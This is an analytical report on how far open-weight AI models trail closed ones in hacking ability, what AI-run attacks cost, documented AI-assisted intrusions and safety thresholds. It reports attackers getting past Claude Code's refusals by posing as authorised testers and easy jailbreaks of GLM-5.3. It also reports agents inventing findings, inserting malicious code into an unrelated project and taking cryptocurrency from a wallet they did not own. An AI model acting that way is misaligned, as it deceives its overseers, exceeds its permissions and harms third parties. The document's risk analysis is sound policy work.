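The capability lag measures how long that takes. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula:

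lag = D − T

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index of ability. It was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score that high. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to reach that score.

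### Why open weights matter

A developer that finds people misusing its closed model can tighten its filters, ban the users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once it releases the parameters. People can then copy the model, share it and run it where nobody monitors its use.

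The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests. Users can undo that training, for example by editing the parameters, but they often don't need to. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

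Defenders benefit from open weights too, because they can run a model privately and adapt it to their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst might manage the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest call for more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens.

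GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

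AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the range results less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls on a range, testers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

AISI also compared costs at the developers' list prices:

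| Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

Each of these ratios comes from only one pair of models, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall is a trend and how much is one company's pricing. Extrapolating them also gives very different rates of decline. A 2.5-fold fall in four months would be 15-fold in a year, while a 45-fold fall in five months would be about 9,000-fold. At the first rate, the cost of a $10,000 capability would take 20 months to fall to $100, and at the second it would take six.

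GLM-5.2 came out two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost 22 times as much per task, though on a different set of tasks. Pricing probably explains much of the difference. AISI estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. DeepSeek seems to have cut its prices since May, because $1.19 is about 1.2 cents per million tokens and in May it charged 1.45 cents even for cached text, its cheapest kind of token. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so what it actually paid may differ from these estimates.

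The cost comparison also covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, cost per attempt equals cost per success, but they are presumably the easier ones. If GLM-5.2 succeeded half as often as Opus 4.6 on a harder task, at the same costs per attempt, its cost advantage would shrink from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold. If it succeeded less than 40% as often, Opus would cost less per success.

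### A closer closed competitor

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared its costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. Across seven benchmarks, including one on hacking, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. It was cheaper on five.

This differs from the 45-fold saving because the two comparisons use different closed models. Opus 4.5 was among the best models of its day and was priced accordingly. GPT-5.4 mini performed about as well as DeepSeek, with the same 32% score on CAISI's hacking puzzles, and was already on sale when CAISI ran its tests. So open weights as such contributed little to the low price. Comparing an open-weight model only with an old flagship overstates how much money it saves.

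CAISI's estimate of the lag was also longer, at about eight months. It treats models like students sitting an exam and gives each one an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time. DeepSeek's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was released eight months before it.

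### Kimi K3

In July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, three months earlier.

Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models ran their own code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Whether an open-weight model had caught up by July therefore depended on the test. The lag was three months for completing the range at least once, but it was still growing for building a working V8 exploit.

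The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the evaluators to a few tests. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence about reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $100 to $18,000.

### GLM-5.3

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) dates the launch of GLM-5.3 to mid-August. Z.ai published the parameters only after vetted security partners had tested the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

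Epoch AI ranks models on a hacking index that combines many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the best closed models of October score 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its figure on these scores and seems to count back from October, when it was published. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, as AISI does with its models, gives a lag of four to five months from the same data. The longer figure describes how far behind open-weight models were in October, a lag that grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out.

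Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that require several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular saw a similar progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

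In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code helped GLM-5.3 in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen memorised code help closed models too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is. Both kinds of model may therefore do worse on private code.

Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to measure the cost of a serious attack. Fixes for browser flaws often appear in public source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Irregular thinks that is the most that attackers with many possible targets can afford per operation. It is also far more than the $4.24 Xint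 paid to find a known bug, because writing the exploit is much of the work.

### Why the lags differ

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
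| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, completing The Last Ones once | Mythos Preview | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry, hacking index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months at launch, 6 to 7 by October |

AISI and CAISI agree on how far GLM-5.2 lags the frontier in hacking. CAISI's longer figure for the model includes other subjects, so their apparent disagreement is largely about what to test. Z.ai and other open-weight developers seem to be closer to the frontier in hacking and coding than they are overall.

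The measured lag depends on the choice of benchmarks, even within a subject. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months before it. The lag was eight months on CAISI's benchmarks, which it had committed to in advance and which included some that weren't public. A forecaster who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated the lag in access by six months.

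CAISI also compares US models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open ones. In 2026 the two comparisons cover mostly the same models, but that wasn't always true. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It finds a shorter average lag between open and closed models on general ability, at three months in an estimate from October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. By that measure, open-weight models have not been catching up with closed ones, although AISI finds that they have been in hacking.

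Comparing lags over several years is even harder. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues against using a single set of benchmarks for the whole period because each benchmark is only good at distinguishing models from a particular era. Most recent models score near the top on an old test, so the lag seems to vanish, while most older models score near zero on a new test, so small chance differences determine which came first.

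### Did the price fall before access widened?

The records allow a rough check of the timing on six levels of performance:

| Level | First success | Cheaper model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024, o3, $26 to $200 a task | November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, $0.49 | By September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Opus 4.5's level on AISI's short tasks | November 2025, $12.50 a task | April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | Same model |
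| Opus 4.6's level on AISI's short tasks | February 2026, $15.17 a task | June 2026, GLM-5.2, $6.12 | Same model |
| Opus 4.5's progress on The Last Ones | November 2025, $85 a run | June 2026, GLM-5.2, $46 | Same model |
| Completing The Last Ones | April 2026, Mythos Preview, no published price | No published price | July 2026, Kimi K3, no published price |
| Completing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, $429 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later, $168 | No published test |

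In the three hacking rows with complete prices, the cheap model was the open-weight model, so the price fell on the day that access widened and gave no advance warning. ARC-AGI-1 seems to support the indicator better, because a closed model made a 75% score cheap up to ten months before the open-weight result. But an open-weight model may have reached 75% earlier, which would shorten that lead, and the benchmark tests grid puzzles rather than hacking.

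AISI compared only the first and last models in each case, so it could have missed a cheaper closed model in between. GPT-5.4 mini is a likely example. But GPT-5.4 came out only in March, so its smaller version probably reached a low price only weeks before DeepSeek did, which is too little warning for most defenders to act on.

Zero Energy may turn out differently, but it is too early to score that row. The price has already fallen by more than half among closed models, and if open-weight models take another few months to catch up, the price drop will have come first.

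### Price against the calendar

Someone applying the calendar rule in early 2026 would have added AISI's figure for the 2025 lag, six to ten months with a midpoint of eight, to the date of the first success. The alternative is to assume that the price falls tenfold a year and calculate how long it would take to reach the open-weight model's actual cost.

| Level | Actual wait | Calendar rule | Price rule |
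|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5's level on AISI's short tasks | 5 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| Opus 4.6's level on AISI's short tasks | 4 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Opus 4.5's progress on The Last Ones | 7 months | 8 months | 3 months |

The calendar rule is off by an average of just under three months, and the price rule by about six and a half. Nearly all of that difference comes from DeepSeek's extremely low price. Without it, the two rules do about equally well. But the comparison favors the price rule unfairly, because that rule uses the final price, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. Three comparisons involving two open-weight models are too few to show which rule is more accurate, but they provide no evidence that price predicts the date better.

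In November 2025, Opus 4.5's level of capability already cost only $12.50 a task, which almost anyone could afford. DeepSeek V4 Pro let users run a model at that level without a developer monitoring them, a change that price doesn't measure. Price should matter more for attacks that cost thousands of dollars per success, but the matched comparisons include no such attacks.

The calendar rule also has a weakness because it assumes steady progress. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. If open-weight models had stayed six or seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview, until mid-2027. Counting the same lag from Mythos Preview's announcement gives October or November 2026. GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview in August.

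It is disputable whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of similarly capable models because it, too, can build complete exploits without help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. On Epoch's index, no open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's score by late October.

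Cost per success could still be useful after an open-weight model first succeeds. The calendar rule would have treated July 2026 as the date when the ability to complete The Last Ones became openly available. At one success in ten attempts, an attacker would have needed up to a billion tokens per success on average. A later open-weight model that succeeded every time would cut this by a factor of ten or more, but a record of first successes would not show the change.

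### Restricted release

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, so nobody else could use the model at any price. An actor's cost per success should therefore be measured as the lowest among the models that actor can use. When developers restrict their strongest models, this cost can stay high for people without access while it falls for approved customers.

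Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by about four months. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

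Two months before GLM-5.3's launch, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should work on better security instead. He also points out that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, since a small one such as Qwen 3.6 can run on the attacker's own machine.

The quick arrival of GLM-5.3 supports his view of how long a restriction lasts. But four months is still useful if defenders act in that time, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities found suggest that some did, although they still have to fix the flaws they find. His point about ordinary hacking also implies that restricted release can delay only the attacks that weaker models can't carry out.

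### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight developers can also try to leave hacking ability out. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

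The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but if each attempt costs the same, the cost per success rises by only 12%. The increase would be larger for a longer attack. If an attack took five steps, each as hard as a task on this test, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61% to 35%, and the cost per success would rise by about 74%. Prices usually fall by far more than enough in a year to offset even that increase.

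K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of open-weight hacking ability without reversing it. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which still allows an open-weight model to match the best closed ones. Someone with the parameters and hacking data could also train at least part of the missing skill back in. A group would pay for that training once and could spread the cost over all its attacks.

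If other developers go further than Moonshot, forecasts based on past lags will be too short. Governments could also lengthen the lag. In October, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities. How these rules would apply to open-weight models could matter a great deal, because Chinese companies make the leading ones.

### The hardware for a large open-weight model

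Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The whole model has to be in memory, even with a mixture-of-experts design. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips such as the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need 20 H200s just to hold its parameters. The published sizes for GLM-5.3 are 320 billion and 700 billion parameters, which would need at least three and five H200s respectively.

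A group can rent the chips instead. Suppose a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour and an attack takes ten hours. One attempt would cost $240, but ten attempts run at the same time might cost $24 each, if the server could handle them. Self-hosting therefore makes more sense for attackers with many targets. Someone who wants a single attack would usually pay less by buying tokens from a hosting company, as the $46 range run with GLM-5.2 shows. But a hosting company can monitor its customers and close their accounts, so an attacker may not be able to get both the low list price and freedom from monitoring.

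Small actors get both only when a capable model fits on hardware they own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. If the same held for hacking, a model on the level of Mythos Preview would run on a good home computer by about April 2027. But the finding concerned general performance, and the best open-weight models for hacking are still far too large for a home computer.

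## Whether real misuse follows the price

Tests measure what an AI system can do when someone directs it at a target, so only a record of real attacks can show whether misuse follows a fall in price. For each attack, a forecaster would need to know who was responsible, which model they used, when they started and what they spent, but published cases rarely include all of this.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

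In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, which catalogues known attacks, more cautiously says the group has a "likely China nexus".

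Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. A handful of the break-in attempts succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, and spending on tokens doesn't include that labor.

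Anthropic does not say how much the campaign cost, and it describes the group as well resourced. A state-backed group could probably have paid people to do the same work, so its use of Claude is weak evidence of what small actors can afford. But Anthropic thought that less experienced groups with fewer resources might now be able to run similar attacks, partly because this campaign relied mostly on free, standard tools.

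### Attacks reported in autumn 2026

A year later, someone with far fewer resources seems to have run a much larger campaign against easier targets. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. The hacker started on 25 September with fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites. The agents appeared to run on a mix of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched the campaign as it happened, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

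By those figures, the hacker spent about $4 per site and got into about 8% of them, or $50 per break-in including the failed attempts. That leaves out the hacker's own time and equipment, though Cairn, the program that coordinated the agents, is open source. The cost per profitable break-in may have been much higher, because the $50 figure counts every break-in as a success. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its hacked site held only product support information, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took overall.

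Satter also mentions two earlier cases that the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes criminals working with two extortion groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The criminals' AI agents carried out the break-ins, but a person reviewed every step. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) covers another case, in which an attacker used an agent to get into accounts on OpenCode, an AI coding platform.

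| When | Who acted | Models or tools | Reported outcome | Documented cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | State-sponsored group | Claude Code | About 30 targets, a handful breached | None |
| Reported August 2026 | Russian-speaking extortionists | Cursor, an AI coding tool | 7 organisations breached | None |
| Reported September 2026 | Not named | AI agents, model not named | 25 companies breached, at least 600,000 card records stolen | None |
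| September to October 2026 | One Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Over 100 companies breached | About $5,000 in tokens |
| Reported October 2026 | Affiliates of two extortion groups | Commercial models through OpenRouter, a reselling service | About 62 organisations targeted | None |
| October 2026 | Not named | An AI agent, model not named | 1.4% of OpenCode's users affected | None |

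Only one of the six cases has a documented cost, and there is no earlier price for the same kind of attack to compare it with. These cases therefore can't show whether the price fell before the misuse began.

These cases do show that attackers haven't waited for open-weight models to catch up. Claude Code is a closed product, and both the spies and the extortionists got past its refusals by claiming to be doing authorised security work. The state-backed group came about a year before the lone hacker, which fits the theory that large actors gain a capability first. But breaking into a government agency is a different task from breaking into an online shop, so it isn't clear that the same capability spread.

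### Black October

*AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that some security experts called October 2026 "Black October" after a rush of news about serious vulnerabilities and attacks. The best known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Wikipedia took some of its services offline until it installed the fix.

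Defenders found these flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, so a novice who spent as much on tokens might have found nothing.

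PHP's maintainers released fixes for the flaws on 21 October. That day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen no attacks using them. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that five days later CISA added them to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. These attackers didn't need to pay to find the flaws, because defenders had already found them and published the fixes. For flaws like these, the price to track is the cost of turning a published fix into a working attack, which Epoch AI put at roughly $1,000 for Firefox.

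Some of the incidents made public that month involved no outside attacker. Lake describes an AISI test in July in which an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated software project. In another incident, an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency of little real value from a wallet it didn't own to pay the fees for a coding task. These incidents are relevant to whether developers can control their models, but they are not proliferation, because the organisations running the agents already had the capability. Counting them as misuse would make a price indicator look more or less accurate for reasons unrelated to price.

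### The case that price matters

The hacker's campaign made sense only because attempts were cheap. About 92% of them failed, and at $400 per site instead of $4, attacking the same 1,200 sites would have cost almost half a million dollars. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist Forlini interviewed, said that agents can work day and night for a "fraction of the cost of human attackers", which changes the economics of hacking.

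The numbers support his claim. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, so a hundred break-ins took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, 23 hours of human work would cost $2,760, compared with $50 for the agents. A skilled hacker might be faster, but would have to be about 55 times faster to match the agents' cost, even without counting failed attempts.

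This campaign fits Irregular's prediction that cheaper break-ins would lead to more attacks, though one case can't establish it.

Price doesn't easily explain the timing, however. If costs had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, the same break-ins would have cost $250 to $500 each in autumn 2025. Irregular thinks attackers like this one can afford up to $1,000. A campaign of a hundred break-ins would have cost $25,000 to $50,000, perhaps too much for one person, but a smaller one would have been affordable. Either criminals were slow to adopt the tools, or the earlier models succeeded so rarely that the true cost was far above $500. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, whom Forlini also interviewed, favours the second explanation. She thinks autonomous attacks are spreading mainly because the tools have improved. That improvement would have shown up in a record of cost per success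 on ordinary websites, but not in token prices.

Some attackers may not pay the listed price. The OpenCode attacker spent users' money, and some people lost as much as $1,700. An attacker who runs agents on other people's accounts can ignore the price until the owners notice.

### The case that old flaws are enough

In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026), the security analyst Adrian Sanabria argued that criminals have little use for the most advanced hacking abilities. He accepted that attackers use AI for fake messages, copied websites and parts of real attacks, but he had seen little evidence that they commonly used it to create zero-days, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Attacks on years-old flaws still work on many victims, and criminals want easy money, so they won't do extra work unless they have to.

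A new kind of attack therefore has to cost less or work better than exploiting an old flaw or using a stolen password, which may cost a criminal almost nothing. As Sanabria would expect, the extortionists in The Hacker News' report relied mainly on known flaws and reused passwords. In one case, a single password opened the victim's servers, backups and security software.

Sanabria wrote that zero-day use had not yet increased, but Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, uses Google's data to report that it rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Attackers exploited 127 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. If those totals include the zero-days, the use of already-published flaws grew much faster than zero-day use did, from about three a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers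 think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and turn them into attacks.

The evidence therefore supports his broader point. Most of the growth is in attacks on flaws that defenders already know about, and attackers used only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so the difficulty of finding new flaws does not limit attackers.

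But agents can also make old methods cheaper. Sanabria expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job, but thought a five-figure cost might deter them until open-weight models could reliably complete an attack. Reuters reported the $50 break-ins a month later. Sanabria's argument is a good reason to doubt that the price of a zero-day predicts crime, but it doesn't apply to the price of an ordinary break-in.

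### Lambert's second thoughts on open-weight models

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, went further and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos Preview, had been available to download for over a month when Lambert wrote, with little public sign that much had changed. Lambert thought a leak would have made attacks more common without a sudden jump in risk.

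Three weeks later, after the PHP disclosures, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert still thought others had exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

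Lambert's best evidence is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit can steal files from anyone who visits a malicious website, but the attacker still has to build the site and get people to visit it. A test that ends with a working exploit doesn't include the cost of those steps.

The lack of visible harm after a month is weaker evidence, because criminals need time to learn a new model and investigators need time to notice the crimes. The $50 break-ins had already begun when Lambert made the original claim, but Reuters didn't report them until 19 October. The break-ins don't refute that claim, though, since the hacker seems to have used DeepSeek and Claude Code rather than GLM-5.3.

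### Biology as a contrasting case

Access to a capable model seems to help much less in the biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other only the internet. Both worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus.

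Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models may still have helped a little. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. A later analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62.

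Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial was probably too small to detect even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about what newer ones can do.

The trial gave both groups a laboratory, so the high failure rate in both suggests that lack of skill was the main constraint. Someone working alone would also have to get the equipment and materials, which the trial didn't test.

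A cheaper model changes little when other costs dominate. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 in laboratory work and $100 in tokens, and 5% of attempts succeed. Each success then costs $202,000 on average, and free tokens would reduce this only to $200,000. Retrying laboratory work is also harder than retrying a hack. A hacking agent can try hundreds of sites at once, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment failed and then need new materials.

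Price is therefore a plausible indicator of misuse only where AI does most of the work and attempts are quick to repeat. Attacks on ordinary websites meet both conditions, but laboratory biology doesn't yet.

### Defenders' costs fall too

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the security company's engineers and OpenAI's models searched for flaws in free, widely used software. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects. Trail of Bits also says that a model took one day to build a testing system of a kind that once took skilled researchers weeks. According to Constantin, OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who lack money.

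After finding a flaw, defenders must still check that it is real, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Volunteers maintain much of the software concerned. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but has not sped up defence as much. He thinks this could be temporary, since AI may eventually install fixes automatically.

Until then, cheap discovery by defenders can help attackers. Markovic describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven. Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and Britain, warned in June 2026 that AI was speeding up such attacks and urged organisations to prepare.

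Better defence should raise the cost of real attacks, but prices measured on a fixed test won't reflect this. If repairs halved the share of websites that the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents could enter, each break-in would cost $100 instead of $50. The price on a cyber range whose flaws nobody repairs would keep falling as models improved. Forecasters would need to update the targets regularly, or estimate costs from real attacks as Fagerland did.

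### What incident data leave out

Investigators found two of the best-documented cases because the attackers were careless. Fagerland searched the internet for copies of Cairn that users had accidentally left open and found about two dozen in malicious use. The extortionists had left their records in a folder anyone could read. More careful attackers, who may also be more skilled, are probably missing from the documented cases.

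Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines are even harder to detect. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the hackers used Claude on its servers, but it can't see how people use other models. As more attackers switch to open-weight models, developers will see less of the misuse, which could appear stable while it is growing.

Many victims also stay silent. Of the more than 100 companies on the hacker's list, Satter names three that responded and mentions two smaller ones that confirmed a break-in. Other victims may not know they were hacked.

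AI misuse is also hard to attribute. Investigators may not be able to tell an agent's work from that of a person using automated tools, and public vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Security companies, which supply much of the evidence, benefit when customers fear AI attacks. These problems can make the count of misuse cases too high or too low, and a rising count may partly mean that more people are looking.

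Late discovery affects the leading indicator most directly, because it makes the warning look longer than it was. If a price fell in April, criminals began using the capability in June, and investigators did not notice until October, defenders would appear to have had six months of warning when they had two.

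## What present safety thresholds count

AI developers and governments use thresholds to decide when a model needs extra precautions. Company thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do, while legal ones are mostly based on the computation or money used to train it. Neither kind depends much on the cost of a successful attack, so a dangerous capability could become a hundred times cheaper to use without crossing any of them.

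### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI won't release such a model without safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

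Neither condition includes a price, a number of attempts or a type of user. A model would qualify whether each exploit cost $1 million or $100 to build. Critical is also the top level, so a later fall in price wouldn't change a model's classification.

OpenAI does consider cost when it chooses which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be new, meaning that it could not have been caused with 2021 tools on the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or "for that cost". A fall in price could therefore lead OpenAI to start tracking a risk, but OpenAI doesn't consider price when deciding whether a model has reached Critical.

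GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it was. OpenAI's experts had watched the model turn unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. The definition doesn't quantify "many" or specify how hardened a system must be, so people can disagree about whether these results meet it.

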